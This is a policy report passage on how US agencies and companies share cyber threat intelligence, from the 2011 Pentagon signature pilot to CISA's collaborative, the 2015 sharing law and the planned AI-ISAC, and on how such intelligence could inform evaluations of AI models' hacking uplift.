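The first advisory was detailed enough to help design a test. It listed commands the hackers had typed and explained that they used tools already built into the victims' computers, a practice known as living off the land. A tester could build a network that contains only such tools and see how far a model gets. However, the advisories would not correct the baseline in the example, because they give the five years the hackers kept their access, and the uplift calculation needs the time they take to complete one stage.

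### Signatures that the protected company never sees

A signature is a rule that lets a machine recognise an attacker's activity. Signatures from intelligence work are sensitive, because attackers who obtained one would know which of their tools an agency had spotted. In 2011 the Pentagon tested a way to use them outside government without spreading them widely, by sharing them with a few internet providers that would filter traffic for their customers.

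The Pentagon and DHS launched the pilot in May 2011 for the defence industrial base, the firms that supply the US military. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the NSA developed signatures of malicious code and of suspicious sequences of network behaviour. AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink used these to filter the traffic of 15 contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Other accounts give 17 or about 20 participants. The providers quarantined malicious incoming emails, so a contractor could benefit from a signature without seeing it.

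The arrangement also addressed a privacy concern, since many people would object to the NSA watching private networks. Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn stressed that the programme was voluntary and that the government was not monitoring, intercepting or storing private communications, according to Dark Reading. Infosecurity Magazine reported that he called the signatures the government's "special sauce".

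In August 2011, about halfway through the planned 90 days, Lynn said the pilot had already shown the Pentagon hundreds of signatures it would not have seen before and had stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions, according to *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*, an article by Miles from the Pentagon's own press service.

The Pentagon then commissioned Carnegie Mellon University to evaluate the pilot. The Pentagon shared the study with Congress but did not publish it, so the findings are public only through a Washington Post report. According to ExecutiveGov, a federal contracting news site that cites the Post, the pilot detected 52 cases of malicious activity, only two of them through NSA data that the companies did not already have.

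The study and Lynn may have been counting different things, since one case of malicious activity could include many attempts. But of the two, only the study's figure shows how many attempts the companies would have stopped anyway. The researchers also reported that early signatures were "stale when deployed", according to the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*. The head of US Cyber Command later acknowledged initial shortcomings in how the government had shared the data. He said that officials had applied the lessons and that the industry benefited, according to Defense Daily.

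Two detections out of 52 do not prove that the NSA's knowledge was poor. The count does not reflect severity, and either of the two could have been a serious breach. Many participants were among the best-defended companies in the country, and the researchers thought the measures would help firms with weaker defences more. Large AI developers such as Google, which has its own threat analysts, probably resemble the strong firms. A small AI company without a security team might gain more.

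Signatures also have a technical limit. A 2016 GAO review found that the DHS system protecting federal agencies' networks compared traffic with known malicious patterns but did not look for departures from normal behaviour. Such a system would struggle to detect hackers who "live off the land" by using a network's own tools, because their activity looks like an administrator's. It would also miss a new attack devised by an AI model.

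Signatures could not convey the example finding, because the state group's speed is not a trace that a machine can match. Even if the provider blocked the same group at the AI company's own network, the test team would learn nothing about how the group worked, so it could not correct the threshold or design a better task.

In principle, a provider could run the attack traffic from a model's test through its classified filter and report whether anything matched. This would be a simple version of the sealed tests that agencies might build. A match would show that the model was using methods the agency already knew, but the lack of one would be hard to interpret, since the model might have invented something or used ordinary tools.

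### Enhanced Cybersecurity Services

DHS took over the pilot, and in February 2013 President Obama ordered the department to extend it to all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water and finance. Under the resulting programme, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, DHS shared indicators (technical traces of an attacker, such as a network address or file fingerprint) classified up to Top Secret/SCI. Approved providers used them to protect paying customers, and a large company could also qualify to use them on its own network. The electricity industry has a comparable arrangement, CRISP, run by its information sharing centre.

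The official audit is the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014). Its auditors found slow growth more than a year after the order:

| Measure | Position in spring 2014 |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure companies and other entities taking part | 40 |
| Sectors receiving the service | 3 of 16 (defence, energy, communications) |
| Providers in operation | 2 |
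| Providers added since DHS took over | 0 |
| Organisations with signed agreements, not yet approved | 22 |
| Time to vet a new provider | Up to 8 months |

Another 60 organisations had expressed interest, so lack of demand was not the main obstacle. Most of the 22 with signed agreements lacked the secure facilities, cleared staff or systems that the programme required, and DHS had too few experts to assess them quickly. DHS also left most of the marketing to the providers. The auditors warned that without new customers, providers might have neither the money nor the incentive to join.

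Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, so an AI developer might have qualified as a customer, but no company in that sector was receiving the service in March 2014.

The auditors also looked at the quality of the information. DHS sent providers 50 to 60 indicators three times a week. One provider complained that some were redundant, that the formatting varied, and that most of the information was unclassified and available elsewhere. DHS could not rebut this with data because its analysts reviewed indicators by hand and could not check whether they were accurate or unique to the programme. DHS replied that human review also protected privacy, and it installed an automated analysis system in May 2014.

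Together with the Carnegie Mellon result, the complaint suggests that companies can take on the full burden of handling secrets and receive little they could not have found for themselves. AI evaluators could guard against this by keeping a tally like the pilot's, recording for each finding an agency supplied whether they already had it and whether it changed a test or a threshold. After a year they would know whether the channel was worth the trouble. They could not rely on the pilot's figure instead, because it measured signatures, and agencies' knowledge of tradecraft and timing may be much harder to find elsewhere.

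The NSA now applies this idea in a service for military contractors. Its *DIB Cybersecurity Services* page describes protection based on non-public indicators, open to any company that holds a contract or subcontract with the Pentagon or has access to its non-public information. An AI developer with a defence contract would be eligible. The service would help protect the developer's models from theft but would not provide information about how dangerous they were.

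### When AI developers hold the secret

AI companies can also pass knowledge to agencies. On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in use, according to the Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). These systems scramble information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

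The NSA urged operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both ordinary and quantum computers. It told them to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

Few people outside government learned what the weaknesses were. Anthropic had published a theoretical cryptographic finding two days earlier, but a US official told the Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, and declined to say which companies had made that discovery. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote on social media, "Yes, we were briefed on something." He added that the company could not yet give all the details, according to Arab News. He did not say who had briefed Cloudflare.

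Cloudflare might have been bound by classification, a private nondisclosure agreement or a promise to wait until others had fixed their systems. The government probably cannot classify a company's own discovery merely because the company reported it, but it could classify the NSA's analysis of that discovery.

The public received conclusions without the evidence, and the conclusions differed in tone. The NSA called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a separate statement the same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps protect American networks, said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Both statements can be true, because adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, and a weakness that nobody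 can exploit today may still endanger secrets that must be kept for decades. But without the evidence, an outside cryptographer could not judge how much weight to give each statement.

Restricting the details made sense, because publishing a weakness before organisations can replace the affected systems would help attackers. Telling a few infrastructure firms early gives them time to prepare, but each firm that knows is another place from which a thief could steal the method. CBS News raised the same concern about AI laboratories, given recent evidence that they can be hacked.

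The NSA gained information from the episode but no formal power over the models. It gave instructions to the people who run sensitive government networks, which is its normal job. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others publicly supported the government's guidance on encryption, which placed no conditions on their AI systems.

The secrecy could still weaken civilian evaluators. If an AI model helped find a new weakness in encryption that people rely on, that would be strong evidence of what the model can do. An evaluator would want to know which model it was, how much of the work people did, and whether an ordinary user could repeat it. An evaluator left out of the disclosure could not tell which company's model to examine, and the NSA would then understand the model better than the body responsible for testing it. Developers could avoid this by reporting such discoveries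 to the NSA and the civilian evaluator at the same time, removing dangerous technical details from the evaluator's version if necessary.

Disclosure by companies could also show agencies which classified information would change a test. In the example, the company could send the agency its 20-day baseline and the model's 4-day result, neither of which is a government secret. An analyst who had read the classified report would see that the baseline was wrong for one important group and could start work on a tearline.

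## CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is a standing group, run by the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, in which US agencies and companies exchange warnings about hackers and plan their response to attacks. Unlike a tearline, which only passes information from agencies to companies, the collaborative lets companies reply and tell agencies what they need to know. Its arrangements for AI, however, mostly pass information from developers to the government.

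### Members, plans and chat channels

CISA launched the collaborative in August 2021, a few months after ransomware attacks on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline and the meat processor JBS. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2021), the first partners included Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, three security firms, and the telecommunications companies AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The three telecommunications companies had run the classified filters in the Pentagon's 2011 pilot, when Lumen was called CenturyLink. Membership is voluntary. The NSA, the FBI and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence force, also take part.

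Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, first assigned the group to combat ransomware and plan the response to incidents at cloud providers. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Teams Up with Companies to Defend Critical Infrastructure* reported that she wanted companies and agencies to plan in peacetime how they would respond in a war. Members also exchange warnings and questions in shared chat channels.

Easterly's main offer to companies was help understanding what they were seeing on their own networks. She said CISA could provide this because of its relationships with the intelligence agencies, the police and industry. For example, a company that found a suspicious login might learn that a foreign state was behind it, but not the source of that information.

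The chat channels are unclassified, so uncleared staff can read them. An NSA analyst who knows the state group's 4-day figure can read them too, but is not allowed to post the figure. The analyst can still see what companies are asking and infer which secret findings would matter to them.

CISA still relies on the collaborative. In May 2026 the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, named it among the partnerships through which CISA wanted to work more closely with industry as AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws. MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense* reported that he also planned a new group of agencies and infrastructure operators to examine where adversaries had already positioned themselves inside networks. An evaluator could learn a lot about real defences from that work, but Andersen described it as a service to operators.

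### The AI exercises and the playbook

In 2024 CISA ran two tabletop exercises in which companies, federal agencies and international partners talked through how they would respond to an invented security incident involving AI. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives the aim as capturing information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents", to identify what participants could share and how government and industry should work together. The exercises did not measure how well a model can hack.

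CISA put the lessons into its voluntary AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, released in January 2025. According to CISA's announcement, the playbook is meant to promote cooperation on AI security risks, guide partners in reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, explain the legal protections and means for sharing information, and describe what CISA does with the reports it receives.

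Suppose intruders steal an employee's password at an AI company and use it to reach an unreleased model. The table shows how a report of the incident would move through the process.

| Step | What passes | What a tester could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The developer decides whether to report | Nothing, unless it chooses to | Nothing new |
| The developer reports to CISA | How the intruders got in, what they reached, which weakness they used | How attackers approach AI companies |
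| CISA compares the report with others | Similar methods or targets elsewhere | Whether the attack belongs to a wider campaign |
| CISA warns other partners | Signs to look for and defensive advice | Which methods are in use now |

CISA revised its general incident form in November 2026 to help its analysts recognise when attacks on different organisations belong to the same campaign, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026). Reporters state whether the incident involved malware, deception, hacking techniques or an insider, and the form uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. CISA estimates that a report takes 30 minutes to prepare and complete. A company that signs in can track its report and follow up with CISA.

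This common vocabulary would help a tester choose tasks. If several reports describe intruders who stole passwords and then used the network's own tools, the tester can build an exercise around that sequence. The reports would be less useful for measuring uplift, because victims seldom know how long the attackers prepared.

CISA's announcement lists four purposes, and none is to tell developers how foreign services work so that they can design better tests. Agency knowledge might still reach developers through the warnings CISA sends back, and Easterly's promise of context implies that some of it should. But the process starts with a company's incident, so it will not prompt an agency to volunteer a finding about a group that has not attacked anyone in the collaborative.

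An AI developer that catches hackers using its model can see their prompts, their mistakes and the point at which the model helped them. Security agencies rarely get such a close view. With developers' consent, CISA could share their incident reports with civilian evaluators, who could then compare laboratory results with the help real attackers got. An information sharing centre planned for the AI industry might take on part of this work.

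### Evidence of results

The public case for this kind of cooperation relies heavily on examples. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), a law firm article, cites the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that broke into American telecommunications networks. Companies, the FBI and other agencies worked together to contain the intruders in the US, and they shared information with 80 other countries whose networks were also targets. The FBI praised the collaboration, though it had taken part in it. The response also involved far more than the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, so it is weak evidence of what the collaborative added.

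Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said that CISA had issued fewer alerts over the previous year, which he attributed to lower "staffing and dollars". Alerts are a large part of what companies get in return for their reports, so a decline gives companies less reason to take part.

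Neither account measures how much of the government's information was new to the companies. The evaluation of the Pentagon's pilot measured this by counting the detections that came only from NSA data. CISA's revised form would make a similar count possible. Each report already gets an identification number, so CISA could record whether the report led to a warning, and companies that received the warning could say whether they already knew the information in it.

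### The law that protects companies that share

A company that reports a break-in creates evidence that customers or investors could use against it in court. Competitors that exchange information also risk breaking antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces both risks. The law and the agency are both abbreviated CISA, and a senator has accused an opponent of the law's renewal of confusing the two.

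The Act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators or defensive measures (steps taken to counter a threat) with the government or each other. *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), from the law firm Perkins Coie, adds that shared information is exempt from freedom of information requests and that companies keep their trade secrets and legal privilege. The Act directs agencies to set up procedures for sharing classified indicators with cleared people outside government and for releasing indicators they can declassify, but an agency can still keep a particular finding secret.

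The Act also limits what the government may do with the information it receives. Perkins Coie says federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes, and Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) lists protections concerning regulatory use. These limits should somewhat reassure a developer that would otherwise hesitate to report an incident officials could cite as a reason to restrict its model. But officials could argue that restricting a model capable of hacking is itself a cybersecurity purpose, so a developer might want a written promise before sharing anything relevant to a release decision.

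Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has since renewed it only for short periods:

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 11 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 11 December 2026 | In force through two further extensions |

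Wiley Rein describes the February renewal as retroactive to the original expiry date. This helps companies that shared information during a lapse, but they could not have relied on it at the time.

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, has blocked a long renewal. He wants it to include a ban on government pressure to restrict speech on social media. The dispute goes back to CISA's past work on disinformation. The Trump administration's senior cyber officials have asked for a straightforward extension, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). On 1 November, 35 business associations urged Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill. Only the House version contains one.

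The Act's extension was still unresolved in early December. On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a package of temporary government funding and possibly the defence bill, but its text was still under negotiation (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026). The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reported that negotiators were discussing funding into late March. Earlier extensions of the Act came in funding bills, so another short one is plausible. Without one, the Act would expire on 11 December for the third time.

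The lapses seem to have done limited damage. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reported that the 2025 lapse appeared to have had little effect on sharing, and Daniel had not seen "too much change" either. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or existing ones from sharing more. This is a particular concern for AI, where many developers are new to such arrangements and have no established habit of sharing to maintain during a lapse. The uncertainty could also affect newer programmes. Industry groups told House leaders that Gold Eagle, a Treasury Department clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, depends on the Act, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

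Congress could also update the Act for AI. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model without permission. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House bill would define AI and require the government to be able to share indicators in real time, consistent with the protection of classified information. Faster sharing would help developers defend their networks but would add little to an AI cyber assessment. Because of the exception for classified information, agencies would still control what they release.

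### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

Infrastructure companies and agencies used to meet together under another arrangement, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). DHS, CISA's parent department, abolished it in March 2025. More than a year later, DHS replaced it with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). ANCHOR-CI has four types of council and advises DHS through CISA (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). It will run for two years unless the Secretary of Homeland Security extends it.

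ANCHOR-CI lacks the liability shield that companies had under CIPAC, so members must rely on the 2015 Act for protection. The Act protects the sharing of indicators and defensive measures, but it may not protect the sharing of an AI company's test results. For example, a finding that a model completed one stage of an intrusion in 4 days describes a capability, and no attack has taken place. A developer could discuss such a result frankly with less risk under a separate confidentiality agreement than in a council meeting.

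### CISA's capacity and its access to models

CISA's usefulness to AI developers also depends on whether its staff understand the models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave more than 40 companies and organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that they could test it and secure their own systems. CISA was not among them, according to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The NSA was using the model, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. CAISI, the civilian evaluator, was reportedly testing it too. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's capabilities, but without access CISA's analysts could not try it on the kinds of network they defend.

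Axios noted that the administration had spent the past year reducing CISA's capacity, though it was unclear whether turmoil at the agency had slowed its efforts to get access to Mythos. Other agencies also struggled. In June, government technology leaders complained that the White House had not given them clear direction on how to obtain and use Mythos, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

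DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA obtained full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, about seven weeks after the Axios report. By July it was using Mythos to audit government code, according to sources cited in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). That work is defensive, but staff could use the experience when a member of the collaborative asks whether an attack looks like the work of an AI model.

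The NSA's access also proved unreliable. In late June, parts of the agency lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). An agency that advises on AI hacking can therefore lose the means to check its advice for reasons unrelated to its work.

Acting officials still fill several of CISA's senior posts. Andersen became acting director in February 2026 and still held the post in October, when the agency also had an acting associate director for threat hunting, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026). In November, Chris Butera was acting head of CISA's cybersecurity division. Acting officials can run a programme, but companies may doubt that successors will keep those officials' promises about how CISA will treat sensitive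 reports.

The strategy CISA published in October commits it to working with the intelligence agencies and industry to improve how intelligence informs operations. The agency gave itself 180 days to present a plan, so any benefit to AI developers is unlikely before the spring of 2027. CISA participates in the government's classified cyber benchmark but has no place on the White House's Super Intelligence Force, so the civilian agency that companies know best has limited influence over AI policy.

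### The example finding in the collaborative

The collaborative could not distribute the classified report on the state group, and a tearline posted in its channels would reach many companies with no use for it. The originating agency might well refuse to allow that, since every extra reader makes it more likely that the group will find out. CISA could instead ask the agency for a version marked with one of the sharing labels and restricted to the AI developers.

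The members might also be able to build a baseline themselves. Suppose three security firms in the collaborative have each investigated a break-in by the same group, and found that the stage in question took the group 5, 6 and 7 days. As before, the AI model takes 4 days, and a baseline above 8 days would trigger the developer's extra safeguards.

| Baseline | Uplift |
|---|---|
| 5 days | 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 |
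| 6 days | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 |
| 7 days | 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75 |

All three results fall below the threshold, and no one has released a secret. The results could be too low if the group did preparation that the victims' records do not show. Two more days of preparation in the slowest case would raise the baseline to 9 days and the uplift to 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25, enough to trigger the safeguards.

The agency could settle this by saying whether the firms' timings leave out more than a day of work. That answer would reveal less than the report does, because the companies supplied the numbers, but it would still confirm that someone has been watching the group. The agency would have to approve the answer, and the developer would then decide what to do about its model. CISA, which passed the question along, would have no part in that decision.

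## Information sharing and analysis centers, and the one planned for AI

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a body that an industry runs to pool its members' reports of attacks and pass on government warnings. President Clinton called for such centers in a 1998 directive on protecting infrastructure, and sectors such as water, finance and health care now have them. CISA runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative with its own officials, whereas an ISAC has its own analysts. A few of these analysts can hold security clearances on behalf of hundreds of members who have none. The US government announced plans for an AI version in July 2025 but appears not to have opened it by early December 2026.

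### How secret information reaches members

The electricity industry's centre, E-ISAC, is among the most developed. According to E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026), members report phishing, suspicious logins, malicious software and drones near their sites. They can post anonymously, and E-ISAC removes identifying details before it distributes a report more widely, unless the member agrees otherwise. An automated feed also sends indicators to members' security tools. Through this sharing, a utility that sees an odd login can learn that others have seen the same thing.

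Classified information reaches members by a longer route. An agency briefs the ISAC's cleared staff, who work out which members are at risk and what they could do about it. The staff are not allowed to declassify anything, so they ask the agency to approve a sanitised report, which they then send to members as an alert.

An ISAC's cleared staff contribute their knowledge of its members. An ISAC analyst who spoke to AI test teams every week would probably recognise a finding that mattered to those teams but that an intelligence analyst might miss.

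Utilities have been content with this kind of help. In 2019 Jim Robb, head of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), told a congressional hearing, "We don't need to know the origins", according to Daily Energy Insider's *Energy grid experts see need for more information sharing with government*. He also asked Congress to make it easier for critical industry staff to get clearances. A utility can block a network address reported as malicious without knowing who found it, and it loses little if the address turns out to be harmless. But an AI evaluator who receives a figure for an attacker's speed needs to know how the agency measured it, because a wrong figure could lead a developer to drop a safeguard.

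### CRISP, the electricity industry's sensor programme

The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) lets analysts examine utilities' own network data with the help of classified information. The Department of Energy and industry share the cost, and E-ISAC manages the programme, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Sector Cybersecurity Preparedness*. It works in three steps:

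1. A utility installs a sensor on its information technology (IT) network, and the sensor sends data about activity there to the programme.
2. Analysts examine the data with both classified and unclassified tools and look for patterns across the industry.
3. The programme sends alerts to the sector and gives individual utilities briefings about their own sites.

In CRISP, utilities send their data to analysts who hold classified threat information, whereas the Pentagon's 2011 pilot sent secret signatures out to internet providers. A utility can therefore benefit without building a secure room or clearing its staff. The analysts can also spot a campaign that leaves only slight traces at each of many companies, which a filter on one network would miss. However, the sensors monitor IT networks, and the equipment that runs power stations is often on separate systems they do not cover.

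Power Magazine reported some years ago that the 26 utilities in CRISP served 75% of US electricity customers. The department then hoped to have 100 utilities taking part by the 2021 fiscal year. E-ISAC's 2026 guide gives no current number, but it says the programme is now also open to oil and gas companies.

The remaining customers were much harder to reach. Behr (2016) reported in *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities* that more than a thousand smaller utilities lacked the budget or technical skills to participate fully. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, found in a survey that many members did not have the resources to process the "deluge of threat alerts" they already received, so more information would not have helped them much.

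Participants pay a fee, but the guide does not state the amount. The federal share is also hard to isolate. The Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification* includes CRISP in an $18.5 million request for threat analysis. The request also covers other work, including the Energy Threat Analysis Center, where industry and government experts combine company data with intelligence. The department plans to modernise the sensors to collect data from cloud services, because utilities are moving their systems off their own premises.

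There seems to be no public evaluation of CRISP comparable to Carnegie Mellon's study of the Pentagon's pilot. The E-ISAC guide quotes satisfied members, but E-ISAC chose the quotations, and most are about its services in general. CRISP shows that companies will send data for classified analysis over many years, but not how often the classified part of the analysis finds something that commercial tools would have missed.

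### Separation from the regulator

E-ISAC is part of NERC, which also enforces the reliability standards for the North American grid. A utility that reports a break-in might therefore worry that it is handing evidence to its regulator. To prevent this, E-ISAC's code of conduct separates it from NERC's enforcement work, and E-ISAC carries out no compliance reviews. Members can share more with E-ISAC than the law requires, but a voluntary report does not satisfy a utility's legal duty to report certain incidents.

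This is a useful precedent for AI. A developer would be reluctant to send the NSA candid reports about misuse of its model if the agency's director could use them when deciding whether the model crosses the classified threshold. A similar code could prohibit officials from using voluntary reports in those decisions. The weakness of such a code is that companies have to trust the organisation to follow its own rules, and a developer that has never worked with an ISAC has no experience to base that trust on.

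### What an AI version would collect and return

Sensors on an AI company's office network would detect attempts to steal a model, much as CRISP's sensors detect intrusions at a utility. They would not show hackers using the model through an ordinary account, because that evidence is in the developer's records of user requests and model replies.

| Step | Electricity (CRISP) | Possible AI equivalent |
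|---|---|---|
| What members send | Data from sensors on IT networks | Records of accounts blocked for hacking, and signs of attempted theft |
| What analysts compare it with | Classified and unclassified threat information | The same, plus reports on how state groups work and how long they take |
| What comes back | Alerts and briefings on particular sites | Warnings about current methods, and comparisons with known groups |
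| Who uses it | Staff who defend networks | Security staff and test teams |

A few developers make most of the strongest models, so a small AI centre could have wide coverage from the start, as CRISP did with 26 utilities. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, leaving the developer with no record of its use. An AI centre would learn least about attackers who chose such models, and a careful state group might choose them for that reason.

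User records are also more sensitive than network traffic data because they may contain private conversations, company secrets or the work of legitimate security researchers. A developer could limit the risk by sending records only from accounts it has already blocked for hacking, after removing personal details that analysts do not need. CRISP participants keep ownership of their data, and AI companies would probably insist on the same.

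AI companies already exchange some of this information among themselves. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The last category is the most relevant to AI cyber assessments, because conventional ISACs deal with attacks and would not normally circulate test results showing what a model might do in future. If one developer found that its model could complete a new stage of an intrusion, others could check theirs for the same ability.

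The Forum could supply much of what an AI centre would collect, but its agreement is between companies, so it does not oblige any agency to provide anything in return. Civilian evaluators and small developers outside the Forum have no right to what members share, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much members exchange.

### The government's plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, called for an AI-ISAC to spread information about AI security threats across infrastructure sectors. It gave the task to the Department of Homeland Security, working with CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Through CAISI, a civilian evaluator would have a say in the centre's design and could ask for information useful in tests.

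Nick Andersen, then head of cybersecurity at CISA, said at an industry event on 3 February 2026 that a draft memo on how to set up the centre was circulating among agencies. He knew of no completion date, according to Cybersecurity Dive, which noted that the centre would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an infrastructure sector. The centre would probably help AI companies exchange information and brief the government, which could then warn other businesses.

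The memo set out several options. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that Andersen said the most important thing was to balance government and industry leadership. He also wanted to avoid copying what companies already did. CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* reported his concern that a government centre might run in parallel with industry's efforts instead of in coordination with them. As of July 2026, CyberScoop's page of stories on the subject had nothing newer than those remarks.

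The administration has meanwhile focused on other bodies. In July 2026 it launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, in which AI developers and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and helps speed up repairs, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It does part of what an AI-ISAC might have done, but does not collect information about which groups attack, how they work or how quickly.

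In October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which will coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure organisations and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). An AI-ISAC would connect many of the same groups. Experts thought the force might struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

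CISA may be a less attractive host for the AI-ISAC than it was in 2025. An industry source told Axios that staff cuts and uncertainty about the agency's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). That is one anonymous opinion, but a company is unlikely to send sensitive records to an agency without knowing who will read them.

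### The private AI-ISAC

A private organisation already uses the name AI-ISAC. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), a press release dated 22 October, announced a centre based in Florida at the International Association of Certified ISAOs. An ISAO, or information sharing and analysis organisation, is a looser sharing group that need not serve a single infrastructure sector. AI-ISAC promises a "globally trusted platform" for sharing intelligence about AI threats, with monitoring around the clock.

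The release mentions neither the Action Plan nor any role for the government in founding the centre, and it names no AI developer as a member. Two speakers at the launch event had worked for the Department of Homeland Security, one of them as a branch chief in its intelligence office. Their experience may help the centre understand what agencies can share, but former officials have no right to current secrets. The centre had existed for more than three months when Andersen said in February that he hoped industry would not feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group". A company invited to join "the AI-ISAC" should therefore check which centre sent the invitation.

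### Whether AI needs its own centre

In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the information technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, argues against a new body. It says AI is one of many tools attackers use, and no one has built a separate ISAC for phishing or customised malicious software. In its view, an ISAC is most useful when it considers all the threats its members face and tells them which to deal with first. IT-ISAC also says that it already has forums for AI threats, and that the existing centres exchange information through a national council and have trusted processes for receiving sensitive intelligence. It argues that agencies that have intelligence about AI threats can already share it.

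IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre would compete with it for members and attention, but its argument is strong on network defence. A hospital needs to recognise a convincing fake email, and it makes little difference whether a person or an AI model wrote it. Existing centres have also adapted to AI without a new one. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) says the water industry's centre takes part in Gold Eagle and will pass useful findings to its members. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026), the nonprofit that runs the centre for state and local governments, began a pilot with OpenAI to test how AI can help those governments find and fix weaknesses. The pilot's published lessons could also help evaluators judge how well ordinary public bodies defend themselves.

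The case for a new centre is stronger when the aim is to understand the models. AI developers see how attackers use a model as they work, which other members of IT-ISAC do not. Comparing developers' records of this use with classified information about foreign groups would take analysts who understand both, and a general centre has little reason to hire them. But the Action Plan describes a centre that spreads warnings across infrastructure sectors, which would add little to what IT-ISAC already does. A small group of cleared analysts inside IT-ISAC, working only with AI developers and civilian evaluators, might help assessments more than a new organisation that sent out more alerts.

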